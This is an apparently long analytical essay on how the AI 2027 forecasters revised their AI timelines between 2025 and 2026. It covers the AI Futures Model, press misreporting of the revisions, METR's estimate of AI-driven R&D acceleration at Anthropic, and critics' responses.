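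Todd's finding that almost everybody was too slow applies less well to 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the AI 2025 survey, which closed in January 2025 and had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench. On the computer-use test OSWorld they expected 60%, and the best model reached 72.6%. Their one bad miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

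The larger errors in Todd's comparison mostly concern mathematics and the events of 2026. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected AGI soon predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it much later, so the survey does not help decide between their dates.

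## The January 2026 revision and how it was reported

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario." He added that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published the scenario, that they were now "a bit longer still," and that he usually told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though." The AI Futures Project later reprinted the whole remark.

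This surprised people who knew the scenario mainly by its title. Roon, who works at OpenAI, replied "bro what," according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote that "timelines keep expanding."

### Gary Marcus and the title

The harshest response was Gary Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, had criticised the scenario soon after it came out. He wrote that the United States had built its national policy around an idea with no sound analysis behind it, and was rebuilding its economy around a myth. In his view, Kokotajlo had come to agree with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. He also wrote that AGI was certainly not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

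Marcus was roughly right about the decade, since a median of around 2030 means about even odds of AGI by then. But Kokotajlo had not ruled out AGI before 2029. At the end of December he still gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" within the following year.

Earlier in 2025, Marcus had called the story "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He argued that it depended on a series of unlikely breakthroughs arriving on time. As an illustration, he gave each of eight steps a 5% chance and multiplied the chances, which comes to about 4 in 100 billion.

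That calculation treats the steps as independent, although in the story each one makes the next more likely. For example, a company that has automated its coding can more easily automate the rest of its research. The calculation also gives the probability of the entire plot, but AGI could arrive in 2027 by some other route. Marcus made a stronger argument when he wrote that a delay in the first useful agents would delay everything after them. He also noticed that the forecasters in the scenario's supplement allowed for dates beyond 2050, and complained that readers of the story would never learn this.

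Kokotajlo answered the charge of postponement by saying that the authors' medians had already been later than 2027 when they published the scenario. When a reader asked whether *AI 2027* had honestly reflected his opinions, he pointed to the footnote on its front page and to interviews in which he had given a slightly later date. The launch post on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The later medians explain about one year of the difference between the title and his new date, and the other two years came from a change of mind.

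The title "AI 2027" had already caused an argument. One critic thought the authors would lose their credibility when the year they had named came. One of the authors replied that the team had chosen the name with the help of a survey, that it was not his own first choice, and that they would probably have changed it if the critic had objected before the launch. Another commenter thought the title hardly mattered, because nobody would hold it against the authors if AI was plainly no longer a normal technology by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped them if AI still looked normal by then.

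The title *AI 2027* caused trouble more than a year before 2027 began, because people took it for a confident forecast and saw any later date as a retreat. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that all of the authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years. That is a good reason to set a story in 2027, but a weaker reason to put the year in the title.

### How the AI Futures Model works

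In the last days of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which replaced the two timeline models from April and a separate takeoff model. It simulates a leading AI company's progress in three stages and repeats the simulation thousands of times with different inputs. Some inputs come from data, and others are the authors' guesses.

The first stage ends when the company has an Automated Coder. A simple way to estimate when this will happen would be to extend METR's trend in time horizons until AI can handle tasks that seem long enough. If AI can do half-hour tasks at an 80% success rate at the end of 2025, and an Automated Coder must do three-year tasks (6,000 hours of work) at the same rate, the horizon has to grow 12,000-fold, which takes about 13.5 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, this takes a little over six years, so the Automated Coder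 arrives in early 2032. If it doubles every four months, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2030.

The half hour is invented, but the AI Futures Project gives three years and 5.5 months as Kokotajlo's median inputs at the time. In the model, the horizon depends on effective compute rather than just calendar time. Effective compute combines the computing power a company uses for training with the efficiency of its software, so a better training method counts as extra chips. The doublings take longer if the supply of chips, money or researchers grows more slowly, and less time if AI speeds up research.

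The authors' preferred settings also make each doubling of the horizon easier than the last. Titotal had criticized the same assumption in the April models, and the new forecast still depends heavily on it. Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034 with steady doublings and his other inputs unchanged. It moved back to 2030 if the horizon was also assumed to keep doubling every four months, as it had recently.

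In the second stage, AI has automated coding but people still have better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. The stage's length depends on how good AI's taste is at the start, how fast that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research as a whole. A company with unlimited programming labour can write experiments quickly, but may not have enough chips to run them.

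In the third stage, AI does all the research, and each improvement makes it a better researcher. This feedback becomes an explosion only if AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The ratio *b* summarizes this by comparing the time needed for one doubling of research speed with the time needed for the previous doubling.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *b* is 0.7, the next two take 8.4 and 5.9 months, and the total for any number of doublings never exceeds

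12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

If *b* is 1.2, they take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and the process keeps slowing down.

The April takeoff model calculated the ratio from a single number *r*, which described how quickly research runs into diminishing returns:

*b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Any *r* above 1 makes the doublings speed up. The authors had used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which gives a *b* of 0.64 or 0.78. For the new model, they estimated how fast research taste improves by looking at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. This gave a median *b* of about 1.2 from improvements in taste alone. Successive doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as fast as in the April model.

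Progress can continue even with a median above 1, because the company keeps adding chips. The new model still gives a 38% chance that takeoff will be as fast as the April model's median. But it gives a rapid takeoff a lower probability than before, which was one reason that dates for superintelligence moved later by more than dates for coding.

### Why the coding date moved by three to five years

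The AI Futures Project compared the new model with the simpler of the April models, which extended the time horizon, using Lifland's median inputs for both. The old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if doublings sped up and September 2028 if they did not. The new one gave December 2031, 3.25 to 5 years later. The project broke down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change in the model | Effect on the date |
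|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | about 2 years later |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | about 1 year later |
| Experiments require computing power as well as labour | about 1 year later |
| New values for other inputs, mostly about the time horizon | about 1 year later |

The largest change concerns the years when AI helps programmers but cannot yet replace them. In the April model, an AI that doubled the speed of software research would have made software improve twice as fast forever. The new model includes diminishing returns, so some of the extra speed only offsets the growing difficulty of research. It also uses a lower estimate of how much partly capable AI speeds up research. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the coding error that titotal's critique exposed, and the rest from a more cautious estimate of how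 the speed-up grows.

Disappointing results had a much smaller effect. The authors attribute about 0.6 of the five years to slower growth in the 80% time horizon than they expected. They wrote that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. The revision is therefore better evidence about the quality of the April model than about AI progress in 2025.

The five years also include corrections the authors had already made. They had allowed for diminishing returns in May 2025, and after fixing the coding error they put the old model's median at November 2029. The new model's date of 2032 is two to three years later.

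### Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own forecasts

Both forecasters adjusted the model's results. Lifland again added time in case the model was wrong, moving his forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085. He was glad he had also added time in April, because his date of 2030 for a superhuman coder now looked better to him than the model's December 2028. He also worried that companies might run short of useful training data, which the model does not treat separately.

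He adjusted his takeoff forecast in the opposite direction. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will improve chip design, chip production and the wider economy, so he raised the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. His adjusted forecast for AGI, meaning TED-AI, was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's.

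Kokotajlo used different inputs and got earlier dates. He kept the model's medians, which put the Automated Coder in late 2029 and TED-AI in December 2030, but widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

Kokotajlo accepted the model's dates somewhat reluctantly. He felt intuitively that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, and he expected roughly the events of *AI 2027* to happen a year or two late. He doubted most supposed limits of current AI because developers had overcome so many earlier ones. He did take two seriously, learning on the job and the amount of data that models need, but he thought companies might be able to automate AI research first and solve those problems afterwards.

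But he thought his intuition was probably wrong. METR's trend had become steeper since 2024, which could be the start of the acceleration he expected in theory. He thought it more likely that the trend had steepened because companies had rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing once it took up most of their training compute. He therefore expected progress to slow down within a year or two. A separate rough check also gave a date in the early 2030s. If the leading companies' revenue of about $20 billion kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, comparable to the world economy, around the end of 2031.

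Kokotajlo wrote in his explanation that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he reviewed it in one to three months. This is hard to reconcile with good forecasting practice, because a forecaster who expects to move in a particular direction on average should already have moved. He may not have known how much weight to give the information, but in that case his published median was slightly later than what he believed.

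### What the newspapers reported

The Guardian reported the new forecast on 6 January 2026, in an article that the Irish Examiner also ran. It began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to the article, he and his co-authors now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and their new forecast date for superintelligence was 2034. The article also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had later dates.

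The article barely explained why the dates had changed. The experts it quoted cited AI's uneven abilities and the inertia of the real world, which may be good reasons to expect a delay but were not the main reasons the authors had given. Kokotajlo's comment about slower progress appeared directly after the new dates, as if he were explaining them, although he had posted it more than a month before the model came out. The quotation also stopped just before his own date, "around 2030".

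Other outlets repeated the two dates and added mistakes. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* included "around 2030", but it also presented the November post as an explanation of the December model. It described a delay of about three years, but said the original scenario placed superintelligence in late 2027 and gave 2034 as the new date. Both papers also quoted Marcus's phrase "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". The Independent applied it to the whole narrative, but Marcus had written it about the technical breakthroughs behind one fictional model, Agent-3.

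The figures changed as outlets repeated them. In the Guardian's summary of the darker ending, AI kills everyone by mid-2030. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), published the next day, gave the date as "the mid-2030s". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called 2027 the authors' "central estimate", which most readers would take to mean a median.

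The business magazine Inc. made the worst error, claiming in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI is not yet superintelligent by then. Humanity dies out three years later, and only in one of the two endings.

### The authors' corrections

Later in January, the AI Futures Project published a list of errors in the coverage by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc., the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. It sorted them into three kinds.

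The authors first said that they had never been confident AI would reach any of the milestones in 2027, and that the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had wrongly implied otherwise. That criticism is fair to Inc. but seems harsh on the Guardian, at least as the Irish Examiner printed the article, because the article mentioned a "most likely" guess. The scenario was also less clear than its authors remembered. In a note on uncertainty, Kokotajlo and colleagues described AI's progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess", and added that it could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. They may have meant the speed of progress from that point on, but a reader could easily conclude that the median date was 2027.

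They also objected that every publication except Inc. had compared two different kinds of figure. The year 2027 was the authors' most likely year, while 2034 came from running the new model once with every input set to its median. Such a comparison can show a delay even when nobody has changed their mind. A single run can also give a different date from the median of thousands of runs. With Lifland's inputs, for example, the single run gave 2034 for superintelligence, but the median of many runs for TED-AI, an easier milestone, was about mid-2036.

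The last error was attributing Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo. The new website opened with results from Lifland's inputs, which were labeled as his in the top left corner, but the same four newspapers treated the results as Kokotajlo's view. Reporters would naturally name Kokotajlo because he was *AI 2027*'s lead author, and they could not have told from the date 2034 alone that it came from a colleague whose forecast was much later than his.

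The authors accepted part of the blame. They called comparing the mode with the median wrong "but tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. They also acknowledged that people other than journalists had been confused. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs and noted that they had added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

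The AI Futures Project could have conceded more. The opening paragraph of its December announcement said that the new model predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. This was accurate about the model, but Kokotajlo's own forecast had moved much less, and a reporter in a hurry could hardly be expected to guess that. Readers needed his April median of 2028 to compare his old and new dates for automated coding, and the announcement gave it only in a footnote.

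### The like-for-like change

A fair comparison uses the same forecaster, milestone and type of figure. When a forecast gives only a year, these calculations use the middle of that year, so the changes could be off by about six months.

| Forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for automated coding | 2028 | Late 2029 | about 1.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
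| Lifland's median for automated coding | 2030 | Mid-2032 | about 2 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| Model with Lifland's median inputs, superhuman coder | January 2027 | December 2031 | about 5 years |
| Superintelligence, as the press compared it | Late 2027 | 2034 | about 6.5 years |

The rows for automated coding slightly understate the change, because the April dates are for the superhuman coder, a harder milestone. Even so, Kokotajlo's coding date moved perhaps half as much as the newspapers suggested when they reported a change from 2027 to the early 2030s.

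Repeating the newspapers' mistake with the AGI dates gives an apparent delay of 7.5 years, from mid-2027, when AI reaches human level in the story, to Lifland's January 2035. One year of that comes from switching from the mode to Kokotajlo's median, and four come from switching from Kokotajlo to Lifland. Only the remaining 2.5 years are a change in Kokotajlo's opinion.

Most of that change also predated January. He had moved his AGI median to the end of 2029 in August and to around 2030 in November, so the forecast the newspapers reported added at most half a year. They were right that he had become less confident about early AGI, and a delay of 2.5 years is large for someone who had thought AGI was about three years away. But they reported the delay late and made it sound roughly three times as long as it was.

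On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) was still reporting, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2034. Neither year had been his median at the time in question, and he and his colleagues had by then published earlier dates twice. Six weeks later, Patel (2026) wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

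## The shorter forecasts of April to November 2026

The AI Futures Project published three new sets of forecasts between April and November 2026, each with earlier dates than the last. These are the main changes in Kokotajlo's medians.

| Update | Milestone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April | TED-AI | December 2030 | About mid-2029 |
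| August | Automated Coder (AC) | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | About the end of 2028 | Some time in 2027 |

### April: a faster trend and a lower threshold

Kokotajlo had written in January that he expected to move his dates earlier at his next review, and he did so on 2 April. In the AI Futures Project's post, he moved his AC median about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

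Kokotajlo had changed two inputs. He now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that AC required a horizon of one year instead of three, at an 80% success rate. Data supported the first change, since the trend was steeper in the new version of METR's measurements and three newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast growth that began in 2024. He lowered the required horizon because Opus 4.6 impressed him, which is much weaker evidence, since nobody has measured what horizon AC needs.

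The faster trend also had a larger effect than the lower requirement, at least in a simple extrapolation. Starting from a hypothetical time horizon of half an hour, an AI would take about 74 months to reach a three-year horizon at the old rate. Lowering the requirement to one year shortens this by about 9 months, while keeping the three-year requirement but using the faster doubling time shortens it by about 20. Both changes together shorten it by 26 months. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than that, probably because the doublings in his model already sped up over time.

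*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the doubling time in METR's data even lower, at 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. It argued that at least one of three interpretations had to be true: AI would max out the benchmarks without becoming AGI, the fast pace was temporary, or AGI was on track for the late 2020s. Kokotajlo had favoured the second in January, when he expected the growth in reinforcement learning to run out.

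The AI Futures Project also cited evidence from outside the benchmarks. Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers whom the forecasters respected still expected automated AI research sooner than the project did. The project gave this a little weight, reasoning that there would be good reason to doubt AC by 2029 if nobody at the companies expected it.

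### August: coding uplift and revenue

In August, Lifland and colleagues added two ways of estimating when AC would arrive that did not rely on the time horizon, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue. Their forecasts for AC, including the first that co-author Brendan Halstead had published, were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
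| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three disagreed mainly about how long AC could take if it did not come soon. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave a slightly less than 50% chance that it would arrive by the start of that year.

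From August, all the AI Futures Project's forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible, so a pause would make them impossible to check. The project's earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for delays such as government intervention, but some authors had in practice assumed there would be none. Comparisons with the earlier dates are therefore slightly uncertain.

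### The simple uplift model

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to programmers' speed. The simple model assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the extra speed doubled every 5 months, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months.

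Counting from mid-August 2026, this gives May 2028. The formula also shows how much each guess matters.

| Input changed | Date for AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | End of April 2030 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC corresponds to an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The evidence Kokotajlo considered ranged from 1.04 to 4, and these two values give dates for AC more than two and a half years apart. The 32 is the median from the AI Futures Project's full model. Kokotajlo lowered it because companies can also use AI for coding in ways that are less efficient than human work.

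The doubling time came from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model from September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Correcting for Mythos being unusually good for its date raised the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both thought the growth was slower.

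The AI Futures Project acknowledged that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this would not affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration was growing. That is correct if the surveys are comparable, but these two were not quite. The first figure was a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey.

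Staff surveys called for caution for other reasons too. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explained that, taken literally, an uplift of 4 would mean Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI and employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought such an uplift very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and warned that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

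A survey of AI users that METR (2026) published the same month suggests slower growth. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027. By their estimates, the extra value had doubled about every seven months, and using that doubling time in the simple model would move its date to early 2029. The comparison is loose because the survey measured the value of all their work rather than coding speed. Respondents also expected growth to slow down, which the model doesn't account for.

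A reader of the August post made the more basic objection that AI's ability to work alone should count for much more than its ability to speed people up, because even a greatly multiplied output falls to zero if the programmer leaves. The full model partly deals with this by defining AC as the point where AI can do the whole range of coding tasks. The simple model assumes that an uplift of 20 means AI has reached that point.

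### Why Kokotajlo's own median was earlier

Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 was six months earlier than the simple model's date. He took the full model's date and moved it one month earlier because of the August regrading of *AI 2027*. In the full model, the extra speed grows faster as AI approaches AC, because AI takes over a rising share of coding tasks and the resulting research progress speeds up the next improvements.

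The second new method, based on revenue, gave him a similar date. The leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extended this relationship to the revenue they thought a company would have when it reached AC. They expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

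Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on uplift, revenue and the time horizon gave basically the same answer. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three feed into the same simulation, where they only determine how capable an AI must be to qualify as AC. The AI Futures Project admitted that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting his own uplift inputs.

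Lifland again set his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. He allowed less for mistakes than he had with the April 2025 model, because the team had tested the new one much more. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The November update relied mainly on METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which METR published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. METR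 took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is AECI, an internal version of the ECI. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

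METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further in the next year.

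### From a doubled pace to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If the total speed-up is 1.9, the extra pace is 0.9, and 80% of that comes from AI:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.8. Its low figure of 1.3 gives only 1.24, and its high figure of 3 gives 2.6.

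In *AI 2027*, AI's contribution reaches 1.7 about five months later, in the spring of 2027. The forecasters had previously thought this part of the story was well behind schedule.

A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explained why the next day in a blog post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms. If better algorithms normally supply half of all progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

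Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra used a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to become nine times as productive to triple the rate of progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the range at four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so the company needs a larger uplift to maintain fast progress after several months. She guessed about 10 times, close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees had reported in informal polls.

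The same calculation for a speed-up of 1.7 gives a labour uplift of nearly 6, before accounting for the growing difficulty of research. In August Kokotajlo had put the uplift for coding at 2, and AI normally helps with coding more than with the rest of research. If METR was right, he had greatly underestimated how much AI was already helping Anthropic, or Anthropic's uplift had grown much faster over three months than he expected.

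### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They all now thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development by much. In August, Kokotajlo had expected AC in November 2027 but had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. The November change is therefore larger than the dates "November 2027" and "2027" suggest, because SAR is a harder milestone than AC.

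They were less sure about TED-AI, giving it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They thought an AI that could take over AI research would probably still need some time to learn to outperform experts in every other field.

They used several methods to forecast SAR.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
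| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further acceleration as AI automates more of the research, so SAR could arrive before the dates they give. But the employees' reports may be too high, and Davidson's model assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone.

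The last method runs thousands of simulations and discards those that do not match METR's estimate. In a typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research give this some independent support. Halstead wrote in August that the results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The dates became later when the authors also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May.

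The filtered result is still fragile. Such a large speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining runs are unusual, and their inputs might be unrealistic in ways that also affect the date. The authors warned that they had worked quickly and might have made errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. The warning deserves attention because their April 2025 model contained a coding error. However, most of the simpler methods also pointed to 2027.

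On 11 November Kokotajlo wrote on X that the forecast made him feel afraid, sad and angry, according to 凤凰网. The site wrongly reported in its summary line that his predicted date for SAR had moved five months earlier. The date had moved by about a year or more, and the five-month figure was the real speed-up's lead over *AI 2027*.

### A forecast that gave less than 4%

Before METR's report, the AI Futures Project had in effect made a prediction that could be tested against METR's estimate. In August, the model with Kokotajlo's inputs gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026. With Lifland's or Halstead's inputs, the chance was even lower.

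If 1.7 is right, this was a bad miss. The Brier score, a standard way of grading probabilities, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. A 4% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.96², or 0.92. The worst possible score is 1, and a 50% forecast would score 0.25. The forecast was also for only three months ahead. But the result depends on METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's overall pace had risen by only 1.3, the model's forecast of less than 1.7 would have been correct.

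Part of the error probably came from misjudging conditions at the time of the forecast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main report, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The August forecasters did not have the internal data that METR used.

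Other well-informed people made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz himself was not surprised and thought people should have believed what the companies were already saying. For example, about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate came too late for the August forecast, but it would have justified a revision before November.

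Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's inputs and structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions. One of the leading possible explanations concerns AI coding just short of the AC threshold. They also inferred that each additional ECI point had recently been increasing research uplift by more than before.

Both ideas are about what AI contributes before it can fully automate coding. The forecasters had reduced that contribution in their December 2025 model, partly to correct a coding error and partly out of caution about how uplift grows. METR's estimate suggests they were too cautious.

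Halstead had mentioned two other weaknesses in August. The model's figures for computing power and other inputs dated from December, and he had since begun to expect more investment. The figures also made little allowance for a rumoured backlog of improvements in the first stage of training, which could make progress in 2026 unusually fast. If either explains part of the acceleration, the model underestimated overall progress but was less wrong about AI's share.

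### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra says it also includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the basis for the 80% guess that leads to a speed-up of 1.7.

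The public evidence supports an acceleration but not a precise figure. METR's estimate from the AECI scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its contribution would be 1.32. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks, and it is uncertain how the benchmarks relate to less clearly defined work.

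### Tadepalli's objections

The blogger Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but changed his mind two weeks later. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but not experiment compute. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks this probably happened, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments.

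This would mean that a smaller labour uplift, and therefore less capable AI at Anthropic, could explain METR's results. AI would still be relevant, since Tadepalli argues that the company would have added computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive.

He also doubts the large uplifts that employees report. He calculates that an uplift of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI, and he suspects that few people there would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. He estimates from their answers that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of only about 1.1.

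OpenAI's question is better than asking people how many times faster they work, because they have to think about a trade. But GPT-5.2 is already a capable model, so the answers leave out whatever uplift it provided, and they come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by a lot.

His objection about TED-AI does not depend on the size of the speed-up. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, so its report is relevant to SAR. People who expect a long wait for TED-AI often argue that AI will lack data or clear feedback in other fields, however good it becomes at AI research. METR's results are not evidence for or against that argument, and the step from SAR to TED-AI in the AI Futures Model is still an assumption.

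### Mowshowitz and Erdil on the dates

Mowshowitz accepted most of the evidence but still gave a later forecast. In a second post, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%." He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nobody had something close to SAR by the end of 2028. He thought the new forecasts had moved in the right direction, but worried that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

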